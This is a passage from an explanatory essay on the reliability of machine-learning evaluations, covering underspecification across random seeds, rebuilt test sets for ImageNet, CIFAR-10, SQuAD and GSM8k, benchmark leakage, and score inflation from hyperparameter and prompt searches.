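Littlewood and Strigini still held to their basic message in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made doubts about the tests themselves more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is right. The same doubt applies when developers use one language model to grade another's answers to a million questions. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what testing can show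 depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, rejecting a common belief among people who cited them that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

Most AI products have far lower reliability targets than an airliner. A team that needs its system to be right 99% of the time can support that claim by testing it on 300 fresh cases without a failure, though the result applies only to cases from the same source.

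### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Developers usually choose a system from several candidates before repairing it, and the candidates' scores may give no reason to prefer one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the choice can still matter a great deal.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts show only this difference, so they fit an infection with β = 0.7 and D = 2 as well as one with β = 0.25 and D = 20, because both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. But the two-day infection peaks with about 4.5% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day infection with about 48%. A program that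 fits the model to early data may return either pair of values, depending on where its search starts.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar problem, in which the data reward the wrong behavior. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A model that learns to look for ink will score better on photographs from those doctors but fail when the skin is unmarked. Every model trained for the highest score on such data should have this fault. If the training process is underspecified, some models have a fault and others don't, even though they all get the same score.

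The researchers therefore looked for differences between models, not just for poor performance. They trained several models by the same process, usually changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training, such as a model's starting values. After confirming that the models scored about the same on an ordinary test set, they ran stress tests, which check a specific behavior that the ordinary test doesn't measure.

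For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a standard model, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger collection. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings, and distorted copies of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation across models in percentage points.

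| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Two ResNet-50 models that score about the same on the ordinary test could easily get 17% and 22% of the pixelated images right. The ordinary score didn't reliably predict which would do better on the distorted images. The seed mattered much less for brightness and ObjectNet, and it was never the main problem. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's accuracy by 56 points, so even the best of the 50 was a poor choice for pixelated images. Switching to the larger model helped far more than choosing among seeds, although results still varied by seed.

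The language experiment produced larger differences in behavior. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then adapted each copy to a task 20 times, which gave them 100 models. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated closely with people's, at 0.87 to 0.90.

The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model that ignores gender should rate both pairs as equally similar. The researchers measured how strongly the gap between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier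 research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have learned almost nothing about how much a model relied on gender.

The medical results support the same conclusion but are less certain. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the ordinary test. Ten models for skin conditions differed in accuracy by skin type, but chance could explain most of those differences. D'Amour and colleagues think they underestimated the problem overall, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

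### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) supports that suspicion. Its method searches for models that perform well but rely on different inputs. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, it found three high-performing models whose most important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. Retraining the model ten times would have missed these alternatives. Performance tended to fall as the search added more models, so it can't continue indefinitely.

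*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) examines how differences between seeds affect comparisons of methods in medical imaging. It assumes a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, near the middle of the published range of 0.2 to 2.4. If one model is trained with each of two methods, the difference between their true scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from the seeds alone. Even with unlimited test data, a lead below 2.3 points would have more than a 5% chance of favoring the wrong method. In simulations with realistic tests, developers needed a lead of more than three points, and with fewer than 300 images to classify, six points was not enough.

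These figures may overstate the variation on large tests. The published estimates came from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on bigger ones. The 0.1-point spread on ImageNet fits that expectation. Sanchez and colleagues add that differences within particular groups of patients may remain large even when the overall score is stable, and D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in their stress tests.

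In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from about 68,000 prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. It performed reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, so guessing would score 0.5.) Yet for some patients it predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, with everything else equal. More data did not solve this problem, which occurred even where the data contained many similar patients.

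These studies confirm that models with equal test scores can behave differently, but they concern medical images, gene data and patient records. None of them retrained a large general-purpose language model with different seeds. How much such random differences in training affect the behavior of today's chatbots is therefore much less certain than it is for the smaller models of 2020.

### What stress tests and domain knowledge can do

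Developers can narrow the gap by testing for the behavior they want. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Developers can score the model separately on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. They can test it on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pixelated images. They can also change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman," and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

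If many models score equally well on a test, choosing one that also passes a stress test needn't reduce accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the data for a model that predicts kidney injury, so that the model could no longer rely on hospital schedules. The model still performed just as well on the ordinary test.

Vallon and colleagues achieved the same with their prostate cancer model. They asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival, and used the answers to identify nine features, including age and tumor stage, that should only lower it. They then trained a new model that had to obey these rules. Its AUC was 0.77, the same as the unconstrained model's, and it did better than that model when both had only 100 or 200 training patients. The experiment shows that once clinicians had named a requirement, developers could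 enforce it without measurably reducing performance. Because the test patients came from the same database as the training patients, it doesn't establish that the new model would predict better at other hospitals.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) explains why ordinary data alone can't show which features a model should rely on. If every bird in a collection appears against trees or sky, a model can label the photographs correctly by looking at either the bird or the background. Only the bird is useful for labelling a pigeon in a street, but nothing in the collection shows this. The paper's method trains several models to rely on different features, which reveals that developers have a choice. To pick the right model, they still need examples from the new setting, expert knowledge or some other assumption.

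Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues gave their 100 BERT models stress tests of logical reasoning between sentences, with changes such as spelling mistakes, added negations and irrelevant phrases. Results on different tests were usually only weakly correlated, except when the tests were designed to detect the same weakness. The researchers therefore recommend better methods for designing stress tests for each application rather than one standard set. If developers fix every failure that a stress test reveals, they need fresh examples of the same kind to find out whether the fixes worked.

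Real use eventually turns up the cases that nobody imagined. Adams could count faults that appear once in 5,000 years because thousands of customers had run into and reported them. Developers of AI models can collect such reports too, as the practitioners in Lee and Kahng's interviews did, but only about failures that users notice, and only after the system has failed them.

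## What happened when heavily used test sets were rebuilt

The majority-vote attack shows how misleading scores on a reused test can be when someone deliberately exploits it. Researchers have built new versions of famous test sets and scored existing models on them to find out whether ordinary development makes scores similarly misleading. The models usually ranked in almost the same order as before, but their scores were often much lower.

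The researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can, with the same source, the same instructions to the people who label the data, and the same filtering. Nobody could have tuned the old models on the new examples. If a model does worse on them, the drop has three parts:

old score − new score = score inflation + effect of distribution shift + sampling error.

Sampling error is the chance variation in which new examples are drawn, and with 10,000 of them it changes a score by at most about one percentage point. Distribution shift occurs because nobody can repeat a collection procedure exactly, so the new examples may be slightly harder. We can't tell from one model's drop in score how much is due to score inflation and how much to distribution shift, but comparing many models of different ages can help separate the two.

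### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two image test sets that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals. Two members of the group labeled these images, a job students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr and, like the original team, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels.

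Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For each test, the table shows the best model, a typical one and an early one.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
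| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Later models' lead over older ones grew on the new images. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, new accuracy plotted against old fits a straight line well, with a slope of 1.11 for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10, so each point gained on the old test corresponds to more than a point on the new one, on average. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, their lead would have shrunk on the new images.

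A slope above 1 may seem to show that newer models cope better with change, but harder images alone could produce it. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and both tests' difficulties follow bell curves. Old and new accuracy are then related by

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount but equally varied, u is 1 and v is negative. With v = −0.45, this formula reproduces all seven CIFAR-10 results in their summary to within half a point. The best models lost fewer points because they were near 100%, where a given increase in difficulty costs less accuracy.

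A single increase in difficulty therefore explains the CIFAR-10 results without overfitting that grows over time. For ImageNet, v = −0.34 fits to within about a point, but the formula predicts that PNASNet would beat AlexNet by almost 30 points, and the actual gap was 28.2. Slight overfitting could explain the difference, but a wider spread of difficulty in the new images would have the same effect.

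Recht and colleagues also note that their design can't detect score inflation that is the same for every model. Detecting it would require a second test set, split at random from the original data and kept hidden for years, and they knew of no such set for either benchmark.

### Why the new ImageNet photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected the step in which workers decide whether a photograph shows, say, a goldfish. They recorded what share of workers selected each photograph and built three test sets from the same pool, using a different rule for each.

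| Rule for choosing new photographs | Average share of workers selecting them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares for the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the rule used. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet. The first rule should have been the fairest, because the original photographs had an average share of 71%.

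*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. The measured share was noisy because only about ten workers judged each photograph. The Flickr pool contained many hard photographs, and some of them got a high share by luck. A new photograph with a measured share of 75% was therefore probably harder than an original with the same share. This is the best-of-twenty problem again, with researchers using a noisy score to choose photographs instead of prompts.

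Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per photograph. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an original photograph matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a replacement, so the new photographs were harder for people to recognize too. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. That remainder includes any score inflation on ImageNet, along with the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

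### Random splits on Kaggle

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle avoid the problem of matching a new test set to the original. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used to score entrants' submissions during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a gap between the scores reflects overfitting or chance.

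*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* used this design to study 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Public and private scores were close in most of them, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps in the largest competitions were about one point at most. Many gaps were larger than chance would produce, especially for the top entries, so some overfitting probably happened, but it was too small to matter for most purposes.

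Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had much larger gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 examples, and the fifth drew its 4,000 examples from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. Their results are therefore reassuring for a team with a large test set, but they provide little evidence about a team that scores its prompts on 500 questions.

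Deliberate tuning can also hurt a team in a real competition. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect Higgs bosons, with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth, and its public results had a sharp peak that its private results lacked.

Results on language tests were similar to those on image tests. In SQuAD, a system reads a passage from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote a new test from other Wikipedia articles and ran over 100 submitted models on it. F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, differed from the originals by 1.5 points on average. A ten-point gain on the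 old test corresponded to a gain of about nine points on the new one (a slope of 0.92), so most of the improvement carried over.

### Why reuse did so little harm

These tests are large, which is part of the answer. For a million models fixed in advance, the union bound limits the error in their scores to only 1.3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers used as their test. That guarantee no longer holds when developers choose models based on earlier scores on the same test. But the error would be much larger only if developers exploited small chance differences in the scores, as the majority-vote attack does.

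Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, while the figure would have been 62% if their errors had been independent. Only the other 15% of images can separate two models' scores, so the typical chance difference between two equally good models is more than a third smaller than it would be with independent errors. By the paper's calculation, developers can test about four times as many such models with the same guarantee.

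Models were even more similar within an automated search for network designs, where pairs agreed on about 97.5% of images. A developer who tries many small variations on one model may therefore see less inflation in test scores than they would expect from the number of attempts. The paper does not settle whether the same holds outside image classification.

Researchers also tend to build only on clear improvements, which protects a test much as the Ladder does. A model that can be described briefly has little room to overfit. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favor any of the explanations they considered, and several may be true at once.

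### Rankings that transfer and scores that do not

Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, uses this pattern to defend benchmarks. In the essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks contribute rankings to science "rather than model evaluations." A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the model that scores higher on one usually scores higher on the other. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

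This explains how a field could make real progress by competing on a few test sets, because a researcher choosing between two designs mainly needs to know which is better. But the ImageNot result is about designs, since the researchers retrained every model. It doesn't show that a model trained on ImageNet would work well on the new images.

Rankings are also less reliable among close competitors. On the new ImageNet test, PNASNet fell from first to third and a model that had been fourth rose to first, though their accuracies on that test were within a tenth of a point of each other. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on pixelated images. Developers late in a trial-and-error loop are usually choosing between models with scores this close.

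A developer who plans to release a model also needs to know how often it will fail. PNASNet was wrong on 17.1% of the old photographs and 27.8% of the new ones, about 60% more errors. Ten years of work on ImageNet had produced better models and ranked them correctly. But every score came from the same photographs, so trial and error could not reveal that accuracy could fall by more than ten points on correctly labeled photographs from the same website that were only a little harder to recognize.

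Engstrom and colleagues' correction shows that most of the drop came from harder photographs, and people would probably make more mistakes on those too. But a user's photographs may also be harder than the test's, and the old score did not show how much accuracy would fall on them. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this a problem of external validity, meaning that the score is right for data like the test data but does not carry over to other data. Across more than 60 kinds of distribution shift and 100,000 models, he found that accuracy on new data usually had a predictable linear relationship with accuracy on the old data.

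### Language models and rewritten questions

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of this overlap by rebuilding GSM8k, a public test of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems and checked that these were no harder than the old ones. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

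Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the original test questions (a correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that these models had partly memorized the questions. A model called Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned to do arithmetic even though its original score was too high.

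In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They then tested 34 models. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording. Across the benchmarks, models' answers to the same question varied with the wording in roughly 15% to 30% of cases.

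The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%, and almost any sensible test would rank models that far apart in a similar order. The lower scores are hard to interpret. Some models may have memorized the original wording, but some paraphrases may also have been less clear, and the researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

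### Leaked answers

Leakage is when test questions or answers enter a model's training data. It can cause a model to overfit a test in one training run, whereas adaptive choice usually takes many rounds of feedback. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. It scored 96.2% on MMLU, while the best model on a public leaderboard scored 80.9%.

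Keeping a test secret prevents leakage, but Allouah and Duchi point out that adaptive choice is still a problem. Leakage and adaptive choice can also combine. If a developer tries several sources of training text and keeps the one that raises the score most, that source may be the one that contains the test's answers. The developer would count the higher score as an improvement and might never learn about the leak.

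*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions, for leakage. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it completely, including any answer options and the reference answer.

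ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated every model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as answered incorrectly.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
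| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the scores were recalculated, ERNIE fell from first place to last of the four models, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. The recalculated scores are not estimates of ability, since a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. The method also doesn't detect a model that learned the answers but doesn't recite them. We can't tell from the reported scores whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four.

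Leakage undermines Hardt's defense of benchmarks more than the drop on ImageNet did, because it helps some models much more than others and so can change their order. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, every model faced harder photographs and lost a similar amount of accuracy, so the models kept their order. Hardt recognizes the danger and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that they are equally prepared. He also warns that a ranking that combines many tasks is less stable, because adding weak models can change the order at the top.

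Developers can also tune models to a benchmark without having its questions, for example by training on similar ones. The November study tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study suggests that such models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. Harder tasks could also explain part of the drop, as they did on ImageNet.

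### What a faithful rebuild repeats

The more closely a rebuilt test matches the original, the more precisely it measures score inflation, but it also copies more of the original's gaps. ImageNet has few pictures of falling snow, so a faithful copy will also have few.

Miller and colleagues' work on SQuAD shows how much this can matter. They also wrote questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, using the same procedure as for the new Wikipedia test. The table gives the average drop in F1 points for the models and for a group of the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions from each source.

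| Source of the passages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell far less than the models' scores, so harder questions are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The best models had matched the researchers on the original test, but the researchers clearly outscored them on all three new sources. The Wikipedia rebuild alone would have shown that the scores were sound, but not that the same models would do so much worse on product reviews.

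## Controlled experiments on hyperparameter and prompt search

Researchers who rebuild a test set can't easily separate score inflation from the effect of harder examples. In a controlled experiment, they can run the trial-and-error loop themselves and select the best candidate twice from the same pool, once by validation score and once by test score. Both selections are scored on the same test examples, so harder examples can't explain a difference between them. In ordinary hyperparameter searches, the inflation is small unless the dataset is also small. Researchers have studied prompt searches less, and the clearest harm there comes from changes that improve results on one task and worsen them on another.

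### Choosing settings by their test score

Textbooks tell developers never to choose hyperparameters on the test set, but widely used code does this. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks a model after every pass through the training data, using the same images that are used to report results, and keeps the best version. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this practice inflates scores.

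They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, a small artificial digit-recognition task called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. In the language tasks, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each of these five benchmarks, they took eight model designs and ran 30 searches per design. Each search went as follows:

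1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets, with the last two equal in size.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random, including the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each setting and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Choose the model with the highest validation score and, separately, the model with the highest test score.
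5. Compare the test scores of the two chosen models.

This required training 36,000 models. In step 5, the model chosen by test score always scores at least as high as the one chosen by validation score, because it has the top score on the test set. But the validation and test sets are random halves of the same data, so neither is a better guide to quality, and the two chosen models should be equally good on average. The average difference between their test scores is therefore the amount by which choosing on the test set inflates the score. The table averages the results over the eight designs for each benchmark.

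| Benchmark | Test examples | Score inflation (points) | Run-to-run variation (points) | Searches with no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 41% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26% |

Thirty equally good models with independent errors would have produced roughly two to four times as much inflation. Real settings differ in quality, and models trained on the same data share many mistakes, so one setting often scores highest on both sets. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing by test score gained nothing, almost always because both methods picked the same setting.

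The inflation became statistically detectable after about three settings on four of the benchmarks, and after about 13 on CIFAR-10. Detectable inflation can still be small. Since the difference can't be negative, a difference of any size in just four of the 30 searches is enough to pass the statistical test.

Fregonara and colleagues compared the inflation with run-to-run variation, measured as the standard deviation of the validation-chosen model's test score across the 30 searches. The inflation was smaller than this standard deviation in 20 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 on the other two benchmarks. In the worst case, it was 1.25 times the standard deviation.

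That comparison somewhat understates how much inflation matters. Averaging over several runs reduces random variation but not inflation, because inflation always raises the score. The run-to-run figure also includes variation from splitting the data differently each time, which doesn't affect developers who all use one fixed test set.

Tuning every design on the test set hardly changed the rankings. The top design stayed first on all five benchmarks, and the full order stayed the same on three. On each of the other two, one pair of neighboring designs swapped places, and they were no more than 0.3 points apart.

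Tuning on the test set can change which model ranks first if only some of the models are tuned that way. On MRPC, DeBERTa came first whether all the models were tuned on validation data or all on test data. But RoBERTa tuned on test data scored 87.1%, while DeBERTa tuned on validation data scored 86.2%, so a reader comparing those two figures would pick the wrong model. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-set tuning does little harm if researchers report it openly, and they encourage researchers to do so. Their results support this, provided that readers also check whether the competing models were tuned the same way.

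### Limits of the reassuring result

Random search ignores earlier scores when it picks the next setting. Most developers, and AI agents that run such searches, use those scores to decide what to try next, which could inflate scores more. Thirty settings is also a short search. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 settings and still found no difference in 16 of 30 searches, compared with 17 before. But they also enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples, which reduces inflation by itself, so this check provides little evidence about longer searches on small test sets. Each experiment also covers a single search, while many groups run searches on the same public benchmark over the years.

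All the scores so far come from test data with the same source as the training data. Fregonara and colleagues also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 replacement images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-chosen models averaged 86.2% and the test-chosen ones 86.1%, so choosing on the test set hadn't produced worse models. But the validation-chosen models had averaged about 94% on the ordinary test images, so their scores fell by nearly eight points, more than 60 times the score inflation. Developers who had never used the test set would have been just as surprised by this drop.

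Developers may also try more candidates than they realize. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) discusses choices about preparing data, such as how to fill in missing values. People who apply machine learning in other fields often experiment with these choices by hand without recognizing this as tuning. They then don't report it or account for it when they evaluate the model.

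### Overtuning: when a search loses its own gains

If every setting's validation score is three points too high, a team will overestimate its model's accuracy but still pick the best setting. The choice suffers only when chance inflates some settings' scores more than others. The validation score can then keep rising while performance on new data falls.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the final leader does worse on fresh data than the best of all the leaders up to that point. To compare different searches, they divide this loss by the most that the search had gained:

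relative overtuning = (best leader − final leader) / (best leader − starting setting),

where each term is performance on fresh data, and the starting setting is the default or the first one tried.

Suppose the starting setting gets 80% of fresh cases right, a leader found halfway through gets 84%, and the final leader gets 83%. The search has lost one of the four points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If the final leader gets only 79%, relative overtuning is 1.25, and the team would have done better to keep the starting setting. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe.

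"Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization" reanalyzed the logs of seven earlier studies, and much of their data was tabular. The logs gave a validation score and a test score for each setting, and the searches were random or could be treated as random. A search overtunes when it switches to a setting with a better validation score but a worse test score than one it had already selected. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70%, including those, lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, overtuning was so severe that the final setting generalized worse than the one the search started from.

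These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader beat the starting setting by more than 0.1 points on the test set, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless ratios. Severe cases therefore make up at least 6% of all searches, and possibly more, since some of the excluded searches may also have ended below their starting point.

However, "severe" overtuning can involve a trivial loss. A search that gains 0.2 points and then loses 0.3 counts as severe, although few users would notice. The test sets were also finite, so the best leader in a log may owe part of its test score to luck, which would make the later loss look larger than it was. Results also varied greatly by study. One had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe overtuning in more than 15% of searches.

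To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Repeated cross-validation reduced the odds by more than a third compared with a single validation set. In cross-validation, developers split the data into parts, use each part in turn for validation, and average the scores. Flexible models were more at risk, with the odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, five times those for a simple linear method. Longer searches also raised the risk, but the effect leveled off.

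Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two versions of Bayesian optimization, an adaptive method that uses earlier scores to choose which setting to try next. Both versions overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did, and one found settings that performed better on fresh data. Adaptive search can still make the reported score less accurate. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimization had a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search but slightly better test performance.

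### When the two studies agree

Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set adds little error to the reported score on average. Schneider and colleagues found that one search in ten chose settings that performed worse than a default. These results are compatible, because the average error in the score can be small even when some searches end with a poor choice. Fregonara and colleagues never checked whether their chosen settings beat a default, so some of their searches may have overtuned as well.

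Both studies suggest that having more data is the main safeguard. In the first, average inflation was 0.12 points with 11,040 test examples and 1.8 points with 509. In the second, overtuning was least common on the largest datasets. A team with thousands of validation examples, and settings that really differ in quality, can usually trust the result of a search. A team with 500 examples should compare the chosen setting with the default on fresh data before adopting it.

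### The winning prompt's score

Prompt writers often have only a few hundred test questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how far the winning prompt's score can be trusted with so few questions.

The first simulation was like the example of twenty equally good prompts, again with 500 questions. With 50 candidates, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time and lay above it the rest of the time.

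They then ran real searches on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used eleven open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods, one of which was DSPy, an automatic prompt-writing tool. Across the two subjects, this gave 176 combinations. Each search produced a shortlist of prompts, which they scored on a separate pool of questions. The table shows how far the top prompt's score exceeded the study's reference value.

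| Subject | Random search | DSPy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Law | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |

Most of the gap in these figures comes from how the reference value is defined, not from score inflation. The reference value is the expected accuracy of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, slightly favoring better prompts. A prompt that scores 40% is only about 5% more likely to be picked than one that scores 35%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a good prompt should beat it even without luck.

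Zhang and colleagues also compared the top prompt's score with an estimate of how well a prompt chosen that way would do on fresh questions. By this measure, the score was only 0.22 points too high on average. That is probably an underestimate, because they simulated fresh questions by drawing repeatedly from the pool they already had, and treated each prompt's accuracy on the whole pool as its true accuracy. The figure therefore excludes any luck the winning prompt had on the pool as a whole.

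They also chose the top prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten random splits. Its score was about 0.8 points lower than when they used the whole pool for both choosing and scoring. Part of that difference arises because half the questions are a poorer guide to the best prompt, so 0.8 points is a rough upper limit on the inflation. Average inflation in these searches was probably below one point, far less than in the simulation with 50 equally good candidates.

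The choice of reference also affects how often the top prompt's score misleads a team deciding whether to replace its default prompt. The score indicated the right decision in 109 of the 176 cases when judged against the study's reference, and in 165 when judged against the estimated fresh-data accuracy of prompts chosen in the same way.

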